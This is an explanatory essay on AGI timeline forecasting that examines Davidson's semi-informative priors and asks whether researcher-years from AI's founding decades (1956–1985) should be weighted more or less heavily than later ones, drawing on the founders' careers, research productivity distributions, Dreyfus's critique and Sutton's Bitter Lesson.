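# Whether AI's Founding Decades Should Count for More per Researcher-Year

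## How effort toward AGI is counted in researcher-years

Histories of artificial intelligence usually begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were among its organisers, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came with a program that proved theorems in logic. The workshop proposal started from a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

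Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are based partly on how much effort researchers have already spent without reaching it. The more effort they have spent, the stronger the evidence that the problem is hard. The natural unit of effort is the researcher-year, one year of work by one researcher. The simplest measure is a headcount, in which every researcher-year has the same weight.

The researchers being counted changed a great deal, though. In the founding decades, from the Dartmouth workshop to the end of 1985, AI was a small field in which a few people set much of the direction. A forecaster who simply adds up researcher-years assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a year of McCarthy's work in 1960 should count for as much as a year of an average researcher's work in 2020.

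### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

The fullest treatment of failed effort as evidence is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy published in March 2021. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not arrived, and he asks what that person should believe about AGI in 2021. The answer leaves out what AI systems have achieved, so it is a starting point for a forecaster to revise.

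Davidson begins with the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of N days. Laplace treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and he initially regards every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

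Davidson counts 64 failures to develop AGI, one for each year from 1956 to the start of 2020, and no successes. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of no AGI for sixteen more years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

He thinks 20% is much too high because Laplace's rule assigns a probability of one half to success on the first trial, before any evidence. Someone who applied the rule in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The forecast also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. The 91% becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

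Davidson's fix is to let the forecaster choose the imaginary observations. The forecaster supplies four inputs: a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes, a start date and a definition of a trial.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Davidson writes it as 1/N, where a larger N means greater expected difficulty, and looks for plausible values in comparable cases. He lists eleven ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved notable conjecture in mathematics has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. From such cases he settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for a calendar year, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ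 by a factor of three or more.

The number of virtual successes, v, is the number of imaginary successes in the record, and it controls how quickly the estimate falls as real trials fail. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, compares two forecasters who start at 1/100 and watch 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200; with ten, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson thinks the estimate falls too slowly with ten virtual successes and far too quickly with a tenth of one, which would cut it to 1/1100 after the same 100 failures. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and uses 1 for most of his calculations.

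With one virtual success the update rule is short:

E(p) = 1/(N + n)

Here E(p) is the forecaster's probability that the next trial succeeds, and n is the number of failed trials so far. (For other values of v, n/v replaces n.) Davidson illustrates this with the weather. You land in an unfamiliar country and see ten dry days. If you had put the chance of rain on the first day at 1/2, it is now 1/(2 + 10) = 1/12. If you had put it at 1/50, it is now 1/60, a much smaller proportional change. In the same way, failed trials lower a forecaster's estimate proportionally less if the estimate was low to begin with.

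The probability of at least one success in the next m trials is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure, which simplifies to m/(N + n + m − 1), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures so far. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, that is 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's central figure for AGI by 2036 when a trial is a calendar year. Without the 64 failures, it would be 5.1%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, the failures lower the figure more, from 13.9% to 8.9%. Any dispute over how to weigh past effort is a dispute over n, so it matters most to people who initially thought AGI might be fairly easy.

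The start date is when failed trials begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. A start date is already a crude weighting, because it gives everything before it zero weight. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but leaves it at 1.5% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000.

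Davidson also considers a start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since then equally would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson rejects equal weights because technological progress was so much slower in ancient times, and he weights each year by world population, economic growth or growth in French income per person. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials. His framework therefore offers a precedent for weighting researcher-years unequally, since he counts a year of effort for less when he believes that less could come of it.

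A forecaster can state the first-trial probability as a guess about the total effort AGI will need, without identifying a first trial. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N is equivalent to an even chance of success within N − 1 trials. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong rejected the whole exercise because a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. The reader is right that nobody can point to the first attempt in AI research, but the calculation doesn't require one. Davidson similarly says that one can drop the talk of trials and read his framework as a probability distribution over total effort, though he concedes that this is still a guess.

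### What counts as one trial

Counting by calendar years gives 1957 the same weight as 2019, although far fewer people worked on AI in 1957. Davidson therefore also defines trials by inputs. In one version, each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system is a trial. He compares three definitions based on researcher-years.

| One trial is | Diminishing returns to research | Trials per year if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate |
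|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year, whenever it was worked (an absolute trial) | None | Rise faster and faster |
| A 1% increase in researchers within a calendar year | Within each year only | Rise in a straight line |
| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far (a proportional trial) | Within years and between them | Stay constant |

Unlike the absolute count, the proportional count gives a researcher-year from 1960 far more influence than one from 2020. A proportional trial is a 1% increase in the field's accumulated researcher-years, so it takes one researcher-year when the total is 100 and 100 when the total is 10,000. Each doubling of the total is worth about 70 trials, whether it takes a dozen people or a hundred thousand. If a forecaster also multiplies a researcher-year by a quality weight to reflect its worth, that adjustment comes on top of this difference.

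Davidson prefers the proportional trial, and his main reason comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant. Past progress makes present researchers more productive if the exponent φ is positive, and makes ideas harder to find if φ is negative. Davidson also assumes that φ is below 1 and that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

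To derive the proportional trial, let R be total researcher-years so far, so that L is the rate at which R grows. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and summing over time gives A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR. Solving for A gives A = kR^m, where k is a constant and m = 1/(1−φ). A 1% rise in R therefore multiplies A by 1.01^m, whatever the value of R. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and technology rises by 2.01%. Equal percentage rises in technology carry equal chances of AGI, so equal percentage rises in R do too.

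The evidence for φ below 1 comes from the twentieth century. In the model, the growth rate of A is δLA^(φ−1), so if φ were 1, that rate would be proportional to the number of researchers. The number of researchers grew exponentially over the century while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, which fits only φ below 1.

Davidson's assumption that each 1% advance in technology has the same chance of producing AGI is a judgement. His reasons are that his uncertainty about the effort AGI needs spans several orders of magnitude, and that successive 1% advances seem to involve similar amounts of real progress. An alternative is that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances. Davidson finds that unappealing because it would make each successive 1% advance likelier to deliver AGI, and he sees no sign that impressive breakthroughs have become more frequent per 1% of progress.

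The absolute trial fits the growth model only if φ is exactly 1, for which Davidson knows no evidence, or if equal absolute steps in technology carry equal chances of AGI and, by the formula above, φ is exactly 0. It also gives odd forecasts when the number of researchers grows exponentially. Each new year then adds a fixed fraction of all previous researcher-years, so new trials keep pace with accumulated failures. After a thousand years of growing, fruitless effort, a forecaster who counted absolute trials would be as hopeful about the next year as ever. Counting absolute trials also concentrates probability around a particular time, such as fifty years in rather than thirty or seventy, which is hard to reconcile with deep uncertainty. Counting 1% increases within each calendar year avoids these results, but Davidson can find no simple link between that definition and the growth model.

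Proportional trials need a starting stock of researcher-years that already exist at the start date, because any percentage increase from zero is infinite. Davidson and Epoch AI both answer that AI did not start from nothing, which is true, but the forecaster still has to choose the size of that stock. Davidson also notes that people join a field partly because it is making progress, so a surge in researchers is evidence that the earlier work was going well, and none of the three definitions takes this into account.

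To turn this into a forecast, Davidson takes 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective research workforce in the United States from 1930 to 2014, as a typical field's growth rate. He then sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate would have the same prospects as under the calendar-year count. AI grew faster, at about 11% a year by his preferred estimate, so each year of AI research brought about 2.5 times as many proportional trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 159 failed trials, and the sixteen years to 2036 as 40 new ones. The formula for m trials gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure. Because he assumes steady growth throughout, the thirty founding years account for nearly half of the failures up to 2020.

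### What a quality weight could measure

Davidson's 11% is a proxy for the figure he wants, which is the growth in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality". His data do not control for quality or measure the workforce directly. His preferred source, the AI Index 2019, reports that peer-reviewed AI papers increased by 11.4% a year over two decades. Other sources track conference attendance, or compare a recent estimate of the field's size with an assumed ten researchers in 1956. Together, the sources suggest growth of anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. Effective effort grew more slowly than these figures if the average newcomer was less able or less well placed than existing researchers, but faster if the field attracted better people as it became famous and rich. Only differences in weight between researcher-years affect these growth rates, because doubling the weight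 of every researcher-year, including the starting stock, would leave them unchanged.

Scientific output is heavy-tailed. A small share of people produces a large share of the total, and the most productive scientists lie far above the typical one. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that about 60% had published only one. The number with n papers fell off roughly as 1/n², so for every hundred people with one paper there was about one with ten. Such extremes average out in a field of many thousands, but in a field of a few dozen, the presence or absence of two or three people can change the average a great deal. Differences between researchers therefore matter particularly when counting researcher-years in AI's founding decades.

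Paper counts, however, are a poor measure of a researcher's quality, and so are salaries. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* argues that today's AI laboratories cannot easily make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them. Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, so choosing the right ones matters a great deal, and one person's improvement can reach a huge number of users. A researcher only twice as productive as the median could therefore earn far more than twice the median salary, so a forecaster who inferred quality from salaries would overstate how much better the highest-paid researchers are.

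Part of the trouble is that "quality" covers at least four things. One is ability, or how good a researcher would be given the same tools and problems as anyone else. Another is output, or what the year of work produced. These can easily differ. A brilliant researcher with a weak computer may produce little, and an ordinary one who enters an unexplored field early may make an important discovery because it was easy to find.

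A researcher-year's relevance to AGI is separate from how skilled or productive the work is. A year spent expertly building a program for one narrow industrial task may bring general intelligence no closer, while a clumsy attempt at a general learner may bring it a little closer. Relevance also determines which researchers to count, since the word "AI" has covered different kinds of work at different times.

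A researcher-year's weight can also reflect how much we learn from its failure, which is the sense closest to the n in the update rule. Davidson gives every trial the same unknown chance p, so giving one trial a weight of 3 amounts to recording three failures. That is reasonable only if the effort had about three times the usual chance of success. Someone who carefully searches the kitchen for keys that are in the car learns very little about how hard it is to find keys. Similarly, an exceptionally able researcher who worked in 1960 on machines far too small for AGI may deserve a high weight for ability but almost none for what we learn from the failure. Starting the count in 2000 because of the cost of computing treats the whole founding period this way.

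When trials are counted by proportional growth in researcher-years, each researcher-year affects the count in two ways. It adds to the trials in its own period, and it adds to the cumulative total against which later growth is measured. Giving the founding decades more weight therefore adds early failed trials and makes each later researcher-year a smaller percentage increase.

Some people would give AI's founding decades extra weight because they think an exceptional group did foundational work then, so a headcount understates how much serious effort has already failed. Others argue for discounting those decades because the founders lacked the computers, data and methods that AGI requires, which makes their failure weak evidence about better-equipped researchers. A forecaster who uses the plain headcount may doubt both claims, or may accept that quality varied but think nobody can measure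 it well enough to justify another number.

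## The case for giving the founding decades extra weight

The case for extra weight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In its founding decades, AI was a small field.
2. It attracted unusually able people.
3. Research output is heavy-tailed, so a few such people account for much of a field's progress.
4. Therefore a headcount understates the effort that went into AI in those decades.

The argument above is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published a worked-out version. People have made parts of it, including two of AI's founders.

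Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes McCarthy as saying in 1978 that AI would need "1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells", five Faradays and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project's funding. Though this sounds like a joke, it measures effort in exceptional people, as the extra-weight argument does. But McCarthy was describing people the field still needed, so his numbers, if taken seriously, imply that AI had not yet had its Einsteins after 22 years, which would weaken premise 2.

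Minsky came closer to the argument when Discover magazine asked him, around the time of his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, whether AI had gone bust in the 1980s. He answered that it "ran out of high-level thinkers". He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people were then working on neural networks and 40,000 to 50,000 on statistical prediction, but he knew of only three or four working on reasoning by analogy, which he thought essential to common sense. In effect, he gave tens of thousands of researchers a weight near zero. But he was judging his own successors, and he was wrong to think neural networks were making little progress, since they are now the basis of nearly all AI.

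The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that AI was still nowhere near human-level intelligence because the goal is very hard, not because its researchers lacked brilliance. The argument for extra weight applies the same reasoning to the founders. Brooks himself, however, counted everyone equally when he estimated that AI research since 1956 totaled a million person-years.

### The four founders

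The main evidence for premise 2 is the record of McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. All four came to AI from other fields, because universities did not yet offer computer science degrees when they trained.

Simon had the longest record. He was a political scientist whose *Administrative Behavior* (1947) examined how people in organisations make decisions. The other three were still in their twenties at the time of the Dartmouth workshop. Newell had studied physics before joining the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Minsky had written a 1954 doctoral dissertation titled "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem", according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). He had also built a machine that simulated a network of nerve cells, and early in his career he invented the confocal scanning microscope, which biologists still use.

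McCarthy was a mathematician with wide interests. His publication list, in a file from his Stanford laboratory's archive, SAILDART (1981), has three entries for 1956: a paper on an economic model, a paper on measuring the value of information, and a volume on automata that he edited with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. But he was a beginner with computers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that he learned to program only in 1955, and then realised that a program he had written in 1948 would not have worked.

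Apart from Simon, the founders had shown promise before 1956 but had not yet done the work that made them famous. Most of the evidence that they were exceptional comes from their work in AI, so it is hard to tell whether they were more talented than later researchers or just worked earlier.

In January 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. This was the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that they had so far simulated only on paper and later took to Dartmouth. *Conjoined Twins*, an article by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes its method. The program treated reasoning as a tree in which each branch is a possible next step. Such trees grow quickly. With ten possible steps at every point, there are a million different paths six steps long. The Logic Theorist therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb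 that dropped unpromising branches, and heuristic search became one of the standard methods of AI. The program worked very well on textbook logic, but Newell and Simon's more ambitious sequel, the General Problem Solver, disappointed.

McCarthy's most influential work was on tools. In a 1960 paper he presented Lisp, a programming language for handling lists of symbols, and AI researchers used it for decades. He also invented garbage collection, in which the computer automatically reclaims memory a program no longer needs. He was an early advocate of time-sharing, in which one computer serves many people at once by switching rapidly between them. According to the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy*, he had the idea in about 1955 and was surprised that IBM was not already working towards it.

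Minsky's best-known proposal for how a machine could represent knowledge was the frame, a structure that holds what a program expects of a familiar kind of situation, with gaps to fill in for each case. He also wrote *Perceptrons* (1969) with Seymour Papert, a book about the limits of a simple neural network. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited work on symbolic AI, which writes knowledge and reasoning as explicit symbols and rules, far more often than work on connectionism, which trains networks of simple units on data. Minsky's part in that shift is hard to judge, because a few dominant people can lead a small field away from a good idea as easily as towards one.

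The four also founded all three of the leading American centres for AI research and graduate education, according to Haigh. Newell and Simon set up a laboratory at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1958 McCarthy and Minsky started the group that became the MIT AI Lab. By 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford, where his project became the Stanford AI Lab. The workshop that first brought the four together produced little research. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *John McCarthy* (2024) reports McCarthy's view that not much was really accomplished there, and another view that its value lay in letting the four meet and plan.

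The founders' influence lasted. Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two gave six of the nine invited papers at the main international AI conference of 1977, according to a count Haigh repeats in a second column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM.

That kind of influence makes it easy to overstate a founder's output, because other people did much of the work. Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, fitted the Logic Theorist into the tiny memory of RAND's computer. Pamela McCorduck notes in the chapter *Allen Newell* of *This Could Be Important* that Newell and Simon's language IPL-V set out the idea of lists of lists before Lisp replaced it. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published A*, the most widely used heuristic search algorithm, in 1968. Anyone who credits the founders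 with all of this and also counts their colleagues as researchers counts the same work twice.

The founders also worked in unusually good conditions. In the Web of Stories interview *Having access to so many great scientists*, Minsky described lunches with Einstein and Gödel and called the Harvard and Princeton of his youth a golden age. From the early 1960s, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, funded well-connected laboratories without competitive review or demands for specific results. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Skinner (2012) argues in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* that the field would not have achieved the same results without this freedom.

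Some of what looks like ability may have been due to money and freedom, since an ordinary researcher with ARPA's support might have done well too. That matters for a weight based on ability, but not for one based on output.

The Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, is the usual evidence that the computing profession rated the founders highly. Minsky won it in 1969 and McCarthy in 1971, and Newell and Simon shared it in 1975. One person won in each year from 1966 to 1974, so Newell and Simon were the tenth and eleventh recipients. AI specialists were therefore four of the first eleven recipients and won three of the first ten awards. Haigh counts four of the first ten recipients in his second column, but his earlier column has the correct total of 11.

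That is a large share for one branch of a young discipline, and no AI researcher won again for 19 years. But awards may reward people for being first as well as for their ability, and in that time the prize committees had turned towards the mathematical theory of algorithms.

### How a growing field dilutes a few exceptional people

If the founders were exceptional, the extra weight due to an average researcher-year from those decades would depend on how many other people were in the field and how uneven their output was.

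Lotka's pattern, in which the number of scientists who write n papers is proportional to 1/n², illustrates how uneven research output can be. If it holds and nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors who write at least ten produce about 45% of all papers. One possible reason is that research needs several skills whose effects multiply, a point Epoch AI makes about pay in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Someone twice as good as a colleague at each of four such skills would be 16 times as productive.

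If 95 researchers in a field of 100 each produce one unit of work a year and the other five each produce 50, the field produces 345 units, 250 of them from the five. The average researcher-year is then worth 3.45 ordinary ones, and the five account for 72% of the work.

If the field grows to 10,000 researchers, including the same five people, total output is 9,995 + 250 = 10,245 units. The average falls to 1.02 units, and the five account for only 2.4% of the total. The average researcher-year in the small field is worth about 3.4 times as much as one in the large field. A year's work in the small field equals 1% of a year's work in the large one by headcount, but 3.4% when weighted by output.

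In general, the average weight is

1 + f(k − 1)

where f is the fraction of researchers who are exceptional and k is how many times the ordinary output each of them produces. The example gives the small field a value of f a hundred times larger than the large field's, and that assumption is responsible for the whole result. If the large field had 500 exceptional people, f would be 5% in both cases and the early advantage would vanish. The table shows how many times as much an average researcher-year is worth in the small field, for different assumptions about the large one.

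| Exceptional people in the field of 10,000 | Each produces 2 times the ordinary output | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 3.37 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Heavy tails therefore do not favour the founding decades by themselves. If AI has always drawn its researchers from the same pool, the number of exceptional people grows in proportion to the field, and the early average is no higher than the later one, except by luck. The argument depends on Premise 2, which has to be that brilliant people made up a larger share of the field in the founding decades than they do now, not only that the founders were brilliant.

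In 1956 AI offered no degrees, no established careers and little money, so perhaps only unusually curious and confident people took it up. But today's field recruits from the whole world and pays its best people extremely well. A field of many thousands could easily contain more than five people as able as McCarthy without anyone noticing, because none of them could shape it as he did.

Premise 1 also weakens over time. Ten people are usually counted as the pioneers at Dartmouth, but the 1977 conference had nearly 1,000 registrants. Because the field grew quickly, most of the researcher-years in the founding decades come from the later part of the period. As an illustration, if the field had 100 researchers for fifteen years and 1,000 for the next fifteen, with the same five exceptional people throughout, the average weight would be 3.45 in the first half and about 1.25 in the second. The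 second half would contain 91% of the researcher-years, so the average for all thirty years would be about 1.45. On these numbers, the argument justifies increasing the weight of the founding decades by less than half, although it may seem to justify tripling it.

The effect is smaller still if a forecaster simply adds up researcher-years. Four founders working only on AI for thirty years would contribute 120 researcher-years. At 50 times the ordinary weight, they would count as 6,000, or 0.6% of Brooks's million. Extra weight for a few people can make a large difference only if the forecaster compares each period's work with the work that came before it, as the proportional count does.

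### When more people cannot replace better ones

So far we have counted an exceptional researcher as some fixed number of ordinary ones. This assumes a large enough group of ordinary researchers could do the same work, and sometimes they can't.

Epoch AI gives the example of a present-day laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a researcher who is merely very good gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with the same two insights. They can't fully replace the superstar, however many the laboratory hires, even though she is only one and a half times as productive as each of them.

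If research were always like this, the five exceptional people in the dilution example would make all the discoveries that matter, and everyone else would add nothing to the pace. The field of 10,000 would then advance exactly as fast as the field of 100, so an average researcher-year would be worth 100 times as much in the small field, rather than the 3.4 times calculated earlier. Counting people would be pointless, and a forecaster would do better to count the years in which the exceptional people were at work, which is close to counting calendar years.

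The truth presumably lies between these extremes, depending on what holds a field back. Quantity fails to replace quality when something other than labour is scarce and someone has to choose how to use it. In Epoch AI's example, the scarce resource is computing power. Computers were also scarce in the founding decades, when AI researchers needed the largest and most expensive machines available. But in the Dartmouth proposal, which Brooks quotes, the founders wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of the computers they had. Many people could share some of that work, such as writing out rules or building a program for a new task, but probably not the invention of heuristic search or Lisp.

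This condition does not single out the founding decades either, since today's best researchers may be just as hard to replace. If there are a hundred times as many of them as in 1960, advocates of extra weight need another reason to think each of the early ones counted for more.

Crowding may be one reason to give the founding decades extra weight. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently for ideas in the same pool, and each finds new ones at a rate proportional to the number left. Extra researchers of the same quality add less and less. If each exceptional person had a 20% chance of finding any given idea in a year, five of them would together find about 67% of the available ideas, and 500 would find practically all of them. A hundred times as many exceptional people would make only about one and a half times as many discoveries,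 so each of the early five would contribute as much as about 67 of the later 500.

Real researchers coordinate and specialise, so this exaggerates the effect. More importantly, it gives early researchers extra weight because they had few competitors, whatever their ability. Under Davidson's proportional trials, each extra researcher-year already counts for less as the total grows, so a forecaster who uses them and then adds a quality weight for crowding counts much the same effect twice. Only differences between the researchers themselves can justify a quality weight.

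## The case for discounting the founding decades

Someone can think AI's founders were exceptional and still think that a headcount gives their years too much weight, since even a brilliant researcher can fail with the wrong method or far too small a computer. People often conflate two arguments for discounting those years. One is that the work was misdirected, because able people spent their careers writing rules and knowledge into programs by hand. The other is that the work was premature, because no method could have produced AGI on the computers of the time.

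Discounting research because it was misdirected lowers the weight of symbolic AI in any decade and leaves early connectionist work unaffected, whereas discounting it because it was premature lowers the weight of all early work, whatever the approach.

### Able people on the wrong road

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), accused the field of going the wrong way less than ten years after the Dartmouth workshop. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found quick early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice took 35 moves to beat the chess program Simon had written with Newell and Shaw. Five government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation, which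 Dreyfus called the field's clearest failure.

He blamed an old philosophical assumption that all thinking consists of small, definite steps. He argued that people use information they are not attending to, tell essential features from accidental ones, and leave meanings vague until a task requires precision. Chess illustrates the last ability. To avoid danger, a program needs a definition of it. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what its capture would expose and who has the initiative, and some of those facts depend on which other pieces are in danger. A program with a short definition plays crudely, and a full definition is circular. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

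Dreyfus compared symbolic AI to alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and that success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. People eventually made gold from lead, but only by changing the atomic nucleus. A forecaster who had counted the alchemists' years as failed trials would have badly overestimated how hard the task was for nuclear physicists. If symbolic AI resembles alchemy, counting its researcher-years at full weight is the same mistake.

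Dreyfus's diagnosis does not quite support a discount on symbolic AI, though, because he blamed the digital computer itself. He thought that translating natural language and recognising varied, distorted patterns would need an entirely different kind of machine, and that the brain was the only example. Neural networks running on digital computers now do both. If he had been right, AI research on digital computers would deserve the same discount in every decade, which would leave the founding decades no worse off than later ones.

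Dreyfus's evidence against hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics, has lasted better. The Logic Theorist, which used heuristics, proved 38 of a set of 52 theorems. A program by the logician Hao Wang used none and proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Dreyfus wrote that wherever anyone had made such a comparison, the program without heuristics did as well or better.

Dreyfus extended the criticism in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he also argued that computers are limited by having no body. Anthony Oettinger, who had built an early mechanical dictionary for translation, observed in the preface that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it might be normal in solving very hard problems. If slow progress was normal, the founding decades were ordinary failed trials and deserve ordinary weight.

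Papert, Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that he classed programs a beginner could write as impossible. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books questioned how much the field's old failures in chess showed.

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argues that hand-built knowledge repeatedly lost to search and learning over 70 years of AI research. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision,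 networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton thinks these cases share a mechanism. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which always helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use far more computation. He called researchers' efforts to imitate how they thought their own minds worked "a colossal waste" of their time.

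In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how a group at IBM in the 1970s stopped trying to write down the rules of language and instead trained a statistical model on text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust defence. The group's director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist whose networks learned to read handwritten digits, similarly argued with his colleagues in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that pattern recognition would improve by relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed rules.

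This argument doesn't count against everything the founders did, because Sutton's two general methods, search and learning, both have roots in the founding decades. Heuristic search is only partly general, because it combines search with rules of thumb that people supply. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which IBM had by 1958, searched ahead, learned for itself how to score positions, and beat a Connecticut champion. A forecaster who applies Sutton's lesson carefully would discount work on hand-built knowledge and leave work like Samuel's at full weight.

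### Whether the founders chose badly

One reply is that symbolic methods were the sensible choice on the machines of the time. Sutton partly concedes this, writing that if computing power were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. He adds that researchers have mostly worked as if it were constant. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), describes how the best method changed as machines got faster. On a 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) computer, hand-crafted programs gave the best results. When common machines reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, good programs for reading printed text still used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once machines passed 100 MIPS.

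Hubert Dreyfus's own later work supports the reply. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, compares the symbolic programme with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. The perceptron needed an immense amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs proved theorems and solved puzzles with relatively little. With the computers available, neural network researchers seemed able to do only speculative neuroscience and psychology. The brothers found deep, unrecognised problems in both approaches, and evidence that the computation each needed would grow exponentially as problems became more complex.

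In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. On that view, symbolic AI succeeded early because it suited the computers of the time, while neural networks had to wait for graphics processors, which were designed for other purposes but happened to suit them.

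The reply is a good defence of the founders' judgement, but it does much less to raise the weight of their work, because a sensible choice among the available tools may still have had almost no chance of leading to AGI. The reply also weakens the idea that the founders could have done much better by choosing neural networks, since hardware made those a poor bet too.

Another reply is that a field learns from approaches that fail. Dreyfus himself denied that the money and work had been wasted. He described AI's difficulties as a crucial experiment and the most important evidence anyone had produced against the assumption that thinking consists of definite steps. On this account, the symbolic researchers learned something, and that counts for something if the weight measures output.

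But the field was not good at telling which approaches were dead ends. Minsky and Papert reported that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with disappointing results. Their proofs applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus tell it, almost everyone in AI took the matter as settled, and by 1970 brain simulation had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts". Today's neural networks have many layers. A failed approach also helps later researchers only if they abandon it, and Sutton complained in 2019 that, after decades of evidence, researchers had still not learned to stop building their own knowledge into AI systems.

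The misdirection argument also depends on which research direction was right, and that is still in dispute. Large language models appear to confirm Sutton's lesson, since they apply enormous computing power to a general learning method, but Sutton was doubtful when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025. He granted that the models use massive computation, but pointed out that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that computation plus general methods "keeps winning", but asks for what range of problems, and what researchers should do if present methods reach diminishing returns.

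If language models are on the path to AGI, most of the misdirected work was done in the symbolic era, and the founding decades deserve a large discount relative to the present. If Sutton is right to doubt this, many recent researcher-years are partly misdirected as well. Because recent researcher-years far outnumber those of the founding decades, the discount would then be much smaller.

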